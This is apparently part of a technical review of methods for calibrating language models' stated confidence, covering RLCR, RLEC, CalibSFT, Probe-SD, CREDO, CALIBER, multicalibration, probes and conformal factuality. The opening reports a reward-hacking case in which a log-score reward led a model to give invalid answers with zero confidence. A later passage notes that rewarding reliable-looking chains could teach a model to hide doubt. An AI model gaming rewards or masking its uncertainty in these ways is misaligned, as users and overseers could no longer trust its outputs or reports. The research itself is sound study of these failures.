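Suppose a model's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus the log score of its stated confidence. If its best answer has a 20% chance of being right and it reports that confidence, its expected reward is 0.20 − 0.32 − 0.18, or about −0.30. A surely wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving correctness more weight shrinks this range but never removes it, because the log score's penalties have no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule removes this incentive if correctness has enough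 weight.

A guessing game was used to compare training with the Brier version and the log version. Each prompt showed up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and the model had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Trained with the Brier version, Qwen2.5-7B predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. Trained with the log version, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its ECE and accuracy were both 0.

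The log version did not collapse on HotpotQA, where its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. The model is right more often on this dataset, and the prompt doesn't suggest an answer that is certain to be wrong, so the trick may never have come up during training.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and on mathematics. For HotpotQA, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that high confidence would often be unwarranted. They compared RLCR with correctness-only training and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the first model's responses. They took the unfamiliar questions from six other question sets for the HotpotQA model and five for the mathematics model.

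| Training questions | Method | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | With second model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | With second model | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| | RLCR | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

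RLCR's accuracy was within 1 percentage point of correctness-only training on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, it was 2.3 points higher after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points lower after training on mathematics. The second model ranked answers to familiar mathematics problems better than RLCR did, but had no advantage on other subjects. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 on unfamiliar questions is still large. These averages also hide differences between question sets. On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-only model looked well calibrated because it always stated 85% to 100% confidence and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

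In the HotpotQA version of RLCR, the model also writes a short analysis of what could be wrong before it states its confidence. Telling the trained model to skip this analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model rewarded for correctness alone to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR's reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement in calibration.

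### One reward for every threshold

The RLCR reward is also twice the average score of users with different confidence thresholds, each of whom accepts an answer only if its confidence is above their threshold t. An accepted right answer scores 1 − t, an accepted wrong answer scores −t, and a rejected answer scores 0, so a user breaks even on average by accepting answers that are right with probability t. The earlier example, in which a right answer gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, corresponds to t = 2/3 with the points divided by three.

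If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those with t below c accept the answer, and the average score is

∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2.

Twice this is 2cy − c². The RLCR reward expands to y − c² + 2cy − y², which is also 2cy − c², because y is 0 or 1 and so y² = y. He, He and colleagues (2026) point out this equivalence in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. RLCR therefore suits a developer who doesn't know how reliable each user needs an answer to be. If nearly all users need 95% reliability, a scoring rule that gives high thresholds more weight would suit them better.

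He et al. instead put the threshold in the prompt and train the model to answer or decline accordingly. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, the threshold had no effect on the model's behavior, which He et al. attribute to the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses are right and half are wrong, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether a wrong answer loses 0.11 points (for a threshold of 0.1) or 9 points (for 0.9). The division therefore removes the information about the threshold. Their method, RLEC, omits the division and gradually scales down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable.

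With RLEC, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model declined from 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still below the requested 90%. RLCR had a better answer-or-decline score, averaged over ten thresholds, with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153), but RLEC did better with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.188 against 0.146). Nearly all of RLEC's lead with the larger model came from two tests of obscure facts, on which both methods scored worse than a model that always declined.

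### Confidence stuck on a few values

The RLCR models that He and colleagues trained stated confidence only in steps of 0.1, although the prompt allowed any number of decimal places. Wang and colleagues (2026) found a more serious form of this problem in reasoning models before any calibration training. Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, even for wrong answers, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

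When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model mainly changed how often it reported each of the few confidence values it already used, which brought its average confidence closer to its average accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

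Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model actually states. Suppose the model chooses value i with probability πᵢ, and that stating this value earns uᵢ on average. If J is the average reward over all the values, the gradient for the value's logit is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

Training therefore barely reinforces a value that the model almost never states, even if that value would score much better. Suppose an answer is right half the time, and the model states 0.95 with probability 0.98 and 0.5 with probability 0.02. The average Brier penalty is 0.4525 for stating 0.95 and 0.25 for stating 0.5, so 0.5 is better. But the gradient towards 0.5 is only 0.004, compared with 0.051 if the model stated the two values equally often. With eight responses to a question, there is about an 85% chance that none of them states 0.5.

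Damani and colleagues, by contrast, found that their HotpotQA model used the whole range of confidence after RLCR. The starting model may explain the difference. They began with a base model, and its AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.54 to 0.69. They also started from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which is post-trained, and from Qwen3-8B, the model that Wang and colleagues used. AUROC on HotpotQA reached only 0.58 with both, although RLCR gave a lower ECE than correctness-only training (0.09 compared with 0.38 for OLMo, and 0.23 compared with 0.36 for Qwen3). This supports the view that RLCR can correct a post-trained model's average confidence without teaching it much about which answers are right.

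### A supervised stage before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, uses supervised fine-tuning to spread out a model's confidence before reinforcement learning begins:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own correctness. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30.
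2. Many questions are always right or always wrong, so 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. The researchers draw the same number of responses for each target value, so that the model practises the whole range.
3. The model learns to state the target confidence on all of these responses, but learns the reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

The targets average to the model's actual success rate. In the example, that average is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60. The second step disturbs this match, but reinforcement learning can then correct the resulting errors because the model now states a wide range of confidence values.

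The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on eight sets of mathematics problems, the subject of the training questions, and eight sets of general questions.

| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general | Brier score, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 | 0.292 |
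| RLCR alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.311 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 | 0.232 |

CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on the general questions, so the reinforcement learning stage was necessary. The two stages together had the best results on every measure in the table, and accuracy was nearly 2 percentage points higher than with RLCR alone. CalibSFT also improved average ECE, AUROC and Brier scores for four other calibration rewards. On the smaller Gemma4-E2B, it lowered RLCR's average ECE over six benchmarks from 0.234 to 0.125.

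The model's confidence estimates on the general questions still have much room for improvement. It answered 45.7% of these questions correctly, so stating a confidence of 0.457 for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.248. RLCR alone did worse than this constant, and adding CalibSFT did only slightly better.

### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, take the supervised targets from a probe instead of the model's success rate. The probe reads a reasoning model's hidden state just before the model writes its answer. They trained it on TriviaQA to predict whether the answer would be right. On new TriviaQA questions, the probe's ECE for Qwen3-14B was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence.

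The Probe-SD method samples 20 responses to each training question and replaces the stated confidence in each one with the probe's score. If the model wrote that it was 85% confident and the probe's score is 0.66, the method changes the number to 66% in both the chain of thought and the final line. A second language model then discards responses whose wording clashes with the new number, such as "definitely true" beside 35%. The base version of the model is fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining responses, after which the probe is no longer needed. A variant gives every response to a question the same number, the average of the probe's scores for that question.

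They compared this with training on the share of sampled answers that were right. The unfamiliar questions came from three other factual question sets.

| Model | Source of the target confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| | Share of right answers | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
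| | Probe, averaged by question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Ministral-3-8B | None (original model) | 0.247 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
| | Share of right answers | 0.123 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
| | Probe | 0.029 | 0.140 | 0.783 |
| | Probe, averaged by question | 0.031 | 0.089 | 0.789 |

These gains are large for unfamiliar questions. Isotonic regression fitted on TriviaQA left the original Qwen model with an ECE of 0.274 on the same questions. The question-level version of Probe-SD had a Brier score of 0.141 for Qwen, while a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on each question set would have scored about 0.17, so the model learned more than the difficulty of each set.

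The share of right answers is the more accurate label for the training questions, but it produced a worse-calibrated model. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the probe's scores more easily because they depend only on information in its own hidden state. The share of right answers also depends on factors that the hidden state doesn't capture, and the model can only memorize the resulting variation question by question. To test this, they combined the probe's ranking of the training responses with the range of values from the share of right answers. This lowered ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.228 to 0.145. The opposite combination gave 0.233, so most of the benefit came from the ranking.

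ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains only the final confidence score, ranked unfamiliar answers better than Probe-SD on Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.815, and had a slightly better Brier score (0.136). However, among responses that also stated a confidence within the chain of thought, that number differed from the final score by more than 20 points in 28% of responses with ConfTuner, compared with 0.1% with Probe-SD.

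The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. Its AUROC for telling right from wrong answers to the same question was only about 0.65. The trained model had a similar weakness. Weighting 16 votes by its confidence raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points over a plain vote, a difference that could be due to chance. However, Damani and colleagues reported that confidence-weighted voting beat a plain vote for their RLCR model, so the benefit may depend on how a model learned its confidence.

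Probe-SD also cannot correct mistakes that the probe misses. In a multiple-choice test, Qwen sometimes chose the same wrong answer however the researchers ordered the options. The probe gave those answers an average confidence of 0.67, and all the other sources gave them between 0.65 and 0.89. The evidence for the method comes mostly from short factual questions. On MATH-500, a probe trained on TriviaQA still ranked answers usefully, but its scores no longer matched accuracy.

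### Reading the confidence from two tokens

Another drawback of writing confidence as text is that sampling can produce different numbers after the same reasoning. If a model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 half the time, its average squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. The written number also omits information contained in the model's token probabilities. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced each number written by a correctness-only version of Qwen3-8B with an average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. This raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.820 to 0.886 without retraining, but ECE hardly changed.

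Their method, CREDO, stops using written numbers. It adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written its answer and a short analysis of its uncertainty, the confidence is

c = 1/(1 + e^−(z_H − z_L)),

where z_H and z_L are the two tokens' logits. This number can take any value between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the model's weights. The developer can therefore train it directly by gradient descent on its squared error, as in ordinary supervised learning, and doesn't have to wait for the model to sample a better number. Reinforcement learning still trains the reasoning and the answer, with extra weight on responses whose outcome differs most from the confidence.

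The table shows results on seven sets of mathematics problems, with one training run per row. The last row shows a simpler alternative, in which a separate output learns to predict correctness alongside ordinary correctness-only training.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | RLCR | 49.4% | 0.145 | 0.853 | 0.155 |
| | CREDO | 51.4% | 0.115 | 0.905 | 0.122 |
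| Qwen3-4B | RLCR | 66.3% | 0.186 | 0.836 | 0.185 |
| | CREDO | 68.9% | 0.116 | 0.884 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 | 0.181 |
| | CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.088 |
| | Separate output | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 | 0.111 |

The separate output was much better calibrated than RLCR and not much worse than CREDO, which suggests that direct supervision accounts for much of CREDO's advantage in calibration. Other versions of CREDO also support this. For example, ECE rose to 0.262 when Fan and colleagues kept the two tokens but trained them only through rewards. CREDO's lead over the separate output was larger on programming problems, with an ECE of 0.052 against 0.125.

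CREDO also did well outside its training subject. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on programming had an ECE of 0.117 on mathematics, compared with 0.170 for RLCR, averaged over three runs. But mathematics and programming both have checkable answers and reward careful reasoning, so this is an easier test than moving from mathematics to obscure facts.

CREDO's training target pulls the model's confidence in a particular answer away from that answer's chance of being right and toward the model's success rate on the question. Like CalibSFT, it uses the average of the response's correctness and that success rate, which CREDO measures over eight responses, including this one. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, but a particular chain of reasoning has a 0.9 chance of being right. The training loss is lowest when the model reports a confidence of 0.5625 × 0.9 + 0.4375 × 0.5, or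 about 0.73. Fan and colleagues accept this bias because the mixed target is less noisy than correctness alone and gave better Brier scores in their tests.

The semantic-level reward described earlier, which encourages agreement on correct answers, acts on the distribution of a model's sampled answers rather than a single confidence score. It could make self-consistency a better measure of confidence, but a user would still have to sample several answers.

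### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The first target is the share of sampled responses to the question that are right, a natural choice because nobody can know before the reasoning starts whether a particular attempt will succeed. The second target is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six of eight responses are right, the first target is 0.75 for all eight, and the second is 1 for the six right responses and 0 for the other two.

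Before the model reasons, both kinds of target lead to the same best confidence, 0.75, because the model can see only the question. The success rate differs only in being less noisy. After the model reasons, the choice of target matters more, because training the final confidence on the success rate would teach the model to ignore signs that a particular chain of reasoning had gone well or badly.

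Finlay and colleagues trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They first trained only the earlier confidence, because otherwise it narrowed to a handful of values, much as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The table compares CALIBER's final confidence with RLCR's on new problems of the same kind and on three unfamiliar question sets.

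| Model | Questions | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Mathematics | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.753 | 0.806 |
| | GPQA | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.601 | 0.585 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| | SimpleQA | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| 30B | Mathematics | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.807 | 0.797 |
| | GPQA | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.618 | 0.731 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.808 | 0.857 |
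| | SimpleQA | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.670 | 0.673 |

CALIBER had lower ECE than RLCR in every row, but AUROC improved consistently only for the larger model on unfamiliar questions. On mathematics, RLCR already worked well at 30 billion parameters, so there was little left to gain. The mathematics figures are probably slightly optimistic for both methods, because the researchers chose which version of each trained model to report using the same problems they scored it on.

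To test whether each confidence needs its own target, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets. On mathematics, the swap lowered the smaller model's ECE from 0.028 to 0.024 but raised the larger model's from 0.022 to 0.087. On all three unfamiliar question sets, it raised ECE for both models.

Reasoning changed the smaller model's confidence only slightly on the unfamiliar questions. On average, confidence rose by 5.0 percentage points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. The final confidence therefore seems to depend mostly on information the model could extract from the question before reasoning, as with Xi and colleagues' probe.

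Both models answered only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so reporting a confidence of 0.05 on every question would have given a Brier score of about 0.05. CALIBER's scores were much worse, at 0.163 for the smaller model and 0.214 for the larger one. Training on mathematics had taught the models to lower their confidence on obscure facts, but they were still far too confident.

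## Correcting confidence with the reasoning text and internal states

A developer can also improve a model's confidence estimates without retraining it, by using evidence from its chain of thought or activations. A single rescaling function, such as temperature scaling, takes only the model's scores as input, so it gives two answers with the same score the same confidence, even if one chain of thought compares several candidates and the other shows no hesitation.

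### Opposite errors in the same topic

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show how average calibration can hide such differences. After correcting Qwen3-8B's confidence separately for each topic in MMLU, they examined new computer-security answers with confidence between 70% and 80%. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the model looked well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the chain presented several answers as plausible and 90.6% otherwise, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

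The published percentages imply that the two groups contained only 34 and 53 answers, and the researchers chose this case as an illustration. But they found the same kind of error in six MMLU topics. In those topics, a correction that used neither the topic nor the chain left confidence too high when the chain expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not.

### Multicalibration

A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, so a question about medical regulation can count as both medicine and law. For each group g, Fedorova and colleagues calculate

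error(g) = Σᵥ P(confidence = v | g) × (v − accuracy at v in g)²,

and require it to be at most α/P(g), where P(g) is the group's share of all answers and α is a chosen tolerance. Small groups therefore have a looser limit.

The algorithm repeatedly corrects the worst error it can find:

1. For every group and every confidence value, it compares the confidence with the accuracy of those answers.
2. It selects the combination with the largest value of (share of all answers) × (gap)².
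3. It replaces the confidence of those answers with their accuracy.
4. It repeats these steps until every group is within its limit.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions on a topic, all with confidence 0.75, and gets 75 right. For 40 of the questions, the chain compares several possible answers, and the model gets 20 of these questions right. It gets 55 of the other 60 right. Correcting by topic changes nothing, because average confidence already matches accuracy across the topic. In the group of 40, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.25, so the algorithm lowers confidence to 0.50. The other 60 are then the only answers in the topic still at 0.75, and 92% of them are right, so the next step raises their confidence to 0.92. The Brier score falls from 0.188 to 0.146.

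Each correction lowers the Brier score on the calibration data, but adding groups can still make the final result worse. A correction can give the same confidence to answers that previously had different confidences, and later corrections may not separate them again. Fedorova and colleagues construct a small example in which this happens, so whether chain features help must be tested experimentally.

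They tested the method on Qwen3-8B's answers to four question sets. The initial confidence was the probability Qwen3-8B assigned to its own answer being true. They formed topics by clustering similar questions. They formed groups from the chains using a second model, Gemma4-31B, which was given each chain without the correct answer and answered ten yes/no questions about it. These included whether the chain expressed uncertainty, retracted an earlier claim or checked a step in another way. The table gives Brier scores on new questions. Its first row follows from Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

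| Confidence | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant equal to the accuracy | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same correction for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Chain groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topic and chain groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

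Adding chain groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0%. Chain groups alone did better than topic groups alone on three of the four sets, all except PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. The initial confidence was a weak starting point, since correcting it in the same way for all answers barely beat assigning every answer the same confidence on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Chain groups might help less with a more informative starting score, such as self-consistency.

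A developer may not need a second model to read the reasoning chains. Fedorova and colleagues also grouped answers by the chain's length and by how often expressions such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think" appeared in it. Together with the topic groups, these groups gave about 60% of the improvement on every dataset except PopQA, where they helped little.

### How uncertainty changes along the chain

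Token probabilities can also distinguish chains. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities measures how uncertain it is about that token. Suppose entropy falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 in one chain and from 0.6 to 0.4 in another. Both chains average 0.5, but the model is more certain at the end of the first.

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) use this kind of information to predict whether the final answer is right. They measure uncertainty along each chain in three ways, using entropy, the chosen token's probability, and how sensitive that probability is to the model's weights. They calculate each measure for both the next token and the eventual answer, then record its average in the early, middle and late parts of the chain, the slope of a line fitted to it, and how well the line fits. They fit a logistic regression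 to the resulting 30 features.

The tests covered five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the new method's AUROC was between 0.727 and 0.807, compared with 0.491 to 0.728 for an existing method that averages how concentrated the token probabilities are. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, the new method's AUROC ranged from 0.799 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.519, close to chance, for Qwen2.5 0.5B.

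Entropy was generally higher in chains that ended in a wrong answer, and it fell less steeply as they went on. This difference in slope appears in the paper's abstract and detailed results, although its discussion has the slopes reversed. How closely entropy followed a straight line was a less consistent signal. Correct chains were more linear for Llama 3.1, but incorrect chains were more linear for the reasoning models, so a developer would have to fit the method separately to each model.

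The first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K. A program could use this to abandon bad chains early, although a solution to a school arithmetic problem is often only a few hundred tokens long. Grünefeld and colleagues did not measure calibration.

### Probes that predict correctness

A probe can extract information from a model's hidden states that does not appear in its text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers were right. They split each reasoning chain where the model began a new attempt, often with a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", and gave the probe the last hidden state of each part. Stopping the chain once the probe's confidence was high enough reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

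The table shows how well a probe trained on one question set performed on another, using R1-Distill-Llama-8B. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Training questions | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
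| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

A probe trained on AIME itself had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.10 there. The logic probe ranked answers to these harder problems just as well, but its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE three times as high.

The probe that Xi and colleagues used to retrain a model's stated confidence similarly stayed calibrated on a new set of factual questions but not on mathematics. They fitted it on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time. On EntityQuestions, another factual set, the model's accuracy was only 27% but the probe's ECE was still 0.014, so a change in accuracy alone did not ruin its calibration. On MATH-500, the probe's AUROC was a useful 0.864, but its ECE rose to 0.398 because its probabilities were far too low for a model that was right 94% of the time.

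Other recent results show that even the ranking does not always transfer:

- *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that probes transferred well between GSM8K and the much harder mathematics problems in OlympiadBench.
- *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes across 25 reasoning tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC on a new task was 0.71 if it involved the same type of reasoning and 0.65 if it did not. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 0.67 and 0.62.
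- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far a probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common outcome. On new question sets, a Llama model's probe kept 81% of this advantage, while the probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than the guess on average.

A probe can also be calibrated overall and still miss most errors of a particular kind. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They sampled continuations from many points in each incorrect chain to estimate the model's chance of still reaching the right answer. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start. In other chains, the model had a chance until one step ruined it. In the remaining chains, which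 they call near misses, the model still had a chance throughout.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave a probability of at least 0.5 to 81% of the chains that a single step had ruined and to 47% of the near misses. It missed problems that were out of reach about as often as it missed the ruined chains. The probe was still calibrated overall because incorrect chains were a minority.

The probe's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the chain backtracked. Much of what the probe detected was therefore also available from the text. No single probe found the step that ruined a chain more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step from the chain's length.

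### Whether hedging matches internal confidence

When a model writes phrases such as "I'm not sure", a reader may think it is reporting its own uncertainty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of each step matches the model's internal confidence. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each step from 0 to 1 for how decisive it sounded. Its ratings of short texts had a 0.88 correlation with people's ratings.

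Internal confidence has no single definition, so they estimated it in three ways:

- The running average from *Recurrent Confidence Chain* carries confidence forward from earlier steps.
- Token confidence is higher when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens.
- Sampling consistency measures how stable a step is. The model continues ten times from the text before the step, and the score is the share of continuations that agree with the original step.

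If D is how decisive a step sounds and C is its internal confidence, the match is 1 − |D − C|. A step that sounds 0.9 certain with an internal confidence of 0.6 scores 0.7. The researchers average this score over the range of confidence that each model uses. A high score doesn't prove that wording follows confidence, because two numbers that both stay near 0.9 match well even if they are unrelated.

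Averaged over five question sets, DeepSeek-R1-8B's match scores were 0.771 with the running average, 0.784 with token confidence and 0.660 with sampling consistency. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, scored 0.734, 0.759 and 0.674. Over whole chains, the rank correlation between wording and internal confidence was 0.631 when internal confidence was measured by token confidence, but only 0.104 when it was measured by sampling consistency. Whether a model's hedging seems honest depends heavily on which internal measure is used.

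Decisive wording was also a poor guide to accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-R1-8B was right 6.3% of the time, but its steps had an average decisiveness of 0.68. QwQ-32B was right 11.2% of the time, with a decisiveness of 0.55. Towards the end of a chain, QwQ's wording matched its internal confidence better, while DeepSeek's matched slightly less well.

Gani and colleagues examined the effect of reasoning training by comparing two chat models with versions fine-tuned on long reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level questions.

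| Model and questions | Decisiveness, chat and reasoning | Token confidence, chat and reasoning | Match, chat and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.793, 0.634 | 0.775, 0.842 | 0.781, 0.664 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804, 0.463 | 0.739, 0.787 | 0.797, 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.974, 0.750 | 0.964, 0.874 | 0.900, 0.767 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959, 0.584 | 0.909, 0.822 | 0.854, 0.682 |

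The reasoning versions sounded much more cautious, but Llama's token confidence rose, and Qwen's fell much less than its decisiveness did. Fine-tuning on these chains seems to have taught the models a hesitant style more than it changed their internal confidence. Training on another model's chains does not always have this effect. In DeepSeek-R1-8B, which also learned from a larger model's chains, decisiveness matched internal confidence much better than in Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built on the same base (0.785 against 0.546 on Humanity's Last Exam). Prompting for more honest hedging improved accuracy but barely changed this match.

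### When the chain does not reflect the computation

These results support a more general objection to using chains as evidence: the text may not describe how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues review several findings of this kind. Turpin and others showed that a cue in the prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation, and Chen and others found similar omissions in reasoning models. Paul and others found that changing the intermediate reasoning did not consistently change the answer.

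Fedorova and colleagues reply that their correction requires only a stable relation between the text and the errors, so the chain need not be an accurate account. If answers that follow "I'm not sure" are right half the time, a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for them, whatever caused the model to write those words. The correction would work even if a model sounded especially certain when it was wrong, as long as it did so consistently.

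New training can break that relation. Hesitant phrases became far more common after the fine-tuning that Gani and colleagues studied. A correction fitted to the chat version could treat these phrases as signs of error and lower confidence too much. Rewarding a model for chains that look reliable would be riskier, since the model could learn to leave out signs of doubt. Fedorova and colleagues avoid this incentive by never using their corrected scores in training. A developer would still have to refit the correction for each new version of the model.

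The relation can also fail to hold on new tasks. Qwen3-8B was right on 21% of PopQA questions and 83% of MMLU questions. A correction fitted on PopQA with topic groups raised the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.432. The score was 0.269 with both topic and chain groups and 0.240 with chain groups alone, so all three corrections were worse than none. This was the worst of 12 pairings of question sets. The correction with both kinds of groups beat the uncorrected confidence in the other 11, and it beat topic groups alone in all 12. Signs of doubt in a chain therefore transfer better than topics do, but they do not mean the same thing on every task.

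### Removing unsupported claims

Instead of attaching a probability to a whole response, a developer can remove its least certain claims until the rest is reliable enough. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to choose a threshold for a target error rate α:

1. A language model splits each response to n calibration questions into separate claims and scores each claim. One possible score is how many of five other sampled responses also contain the claim.
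2. People check which claims are true.
3. For each response, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim.
4. It sorts these n thresholds and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new question, it removes all claims that score below this threshold.

Suppose a response has claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the claim scored 0.4 is false. Its threshold is just above 0.4, so the method also removes the true claim scored 0.2. With a better score, the method would remove fewer true claims, but the guarantee holds with any score, even a random one.

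The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the method uses the 18th lowest threshold. Suppose the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Then the threshold the new question needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, and the chance that it is no higher than the threshold used is 18/20, or 90%. In general, the probability that the shortened response contains no false claim is at least 1 − α. A different task or a new version of the model can violate exchangeability.

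Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 questions from each of three sets. For short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of responses with no false claim from about 25% to 80%. On MATH, removing about 10% raised it by about 15 percentage points. The guarantee does not ensure that a response is useful, because an empty response contains no false claims and a shortened solution may no longer include the final answer.

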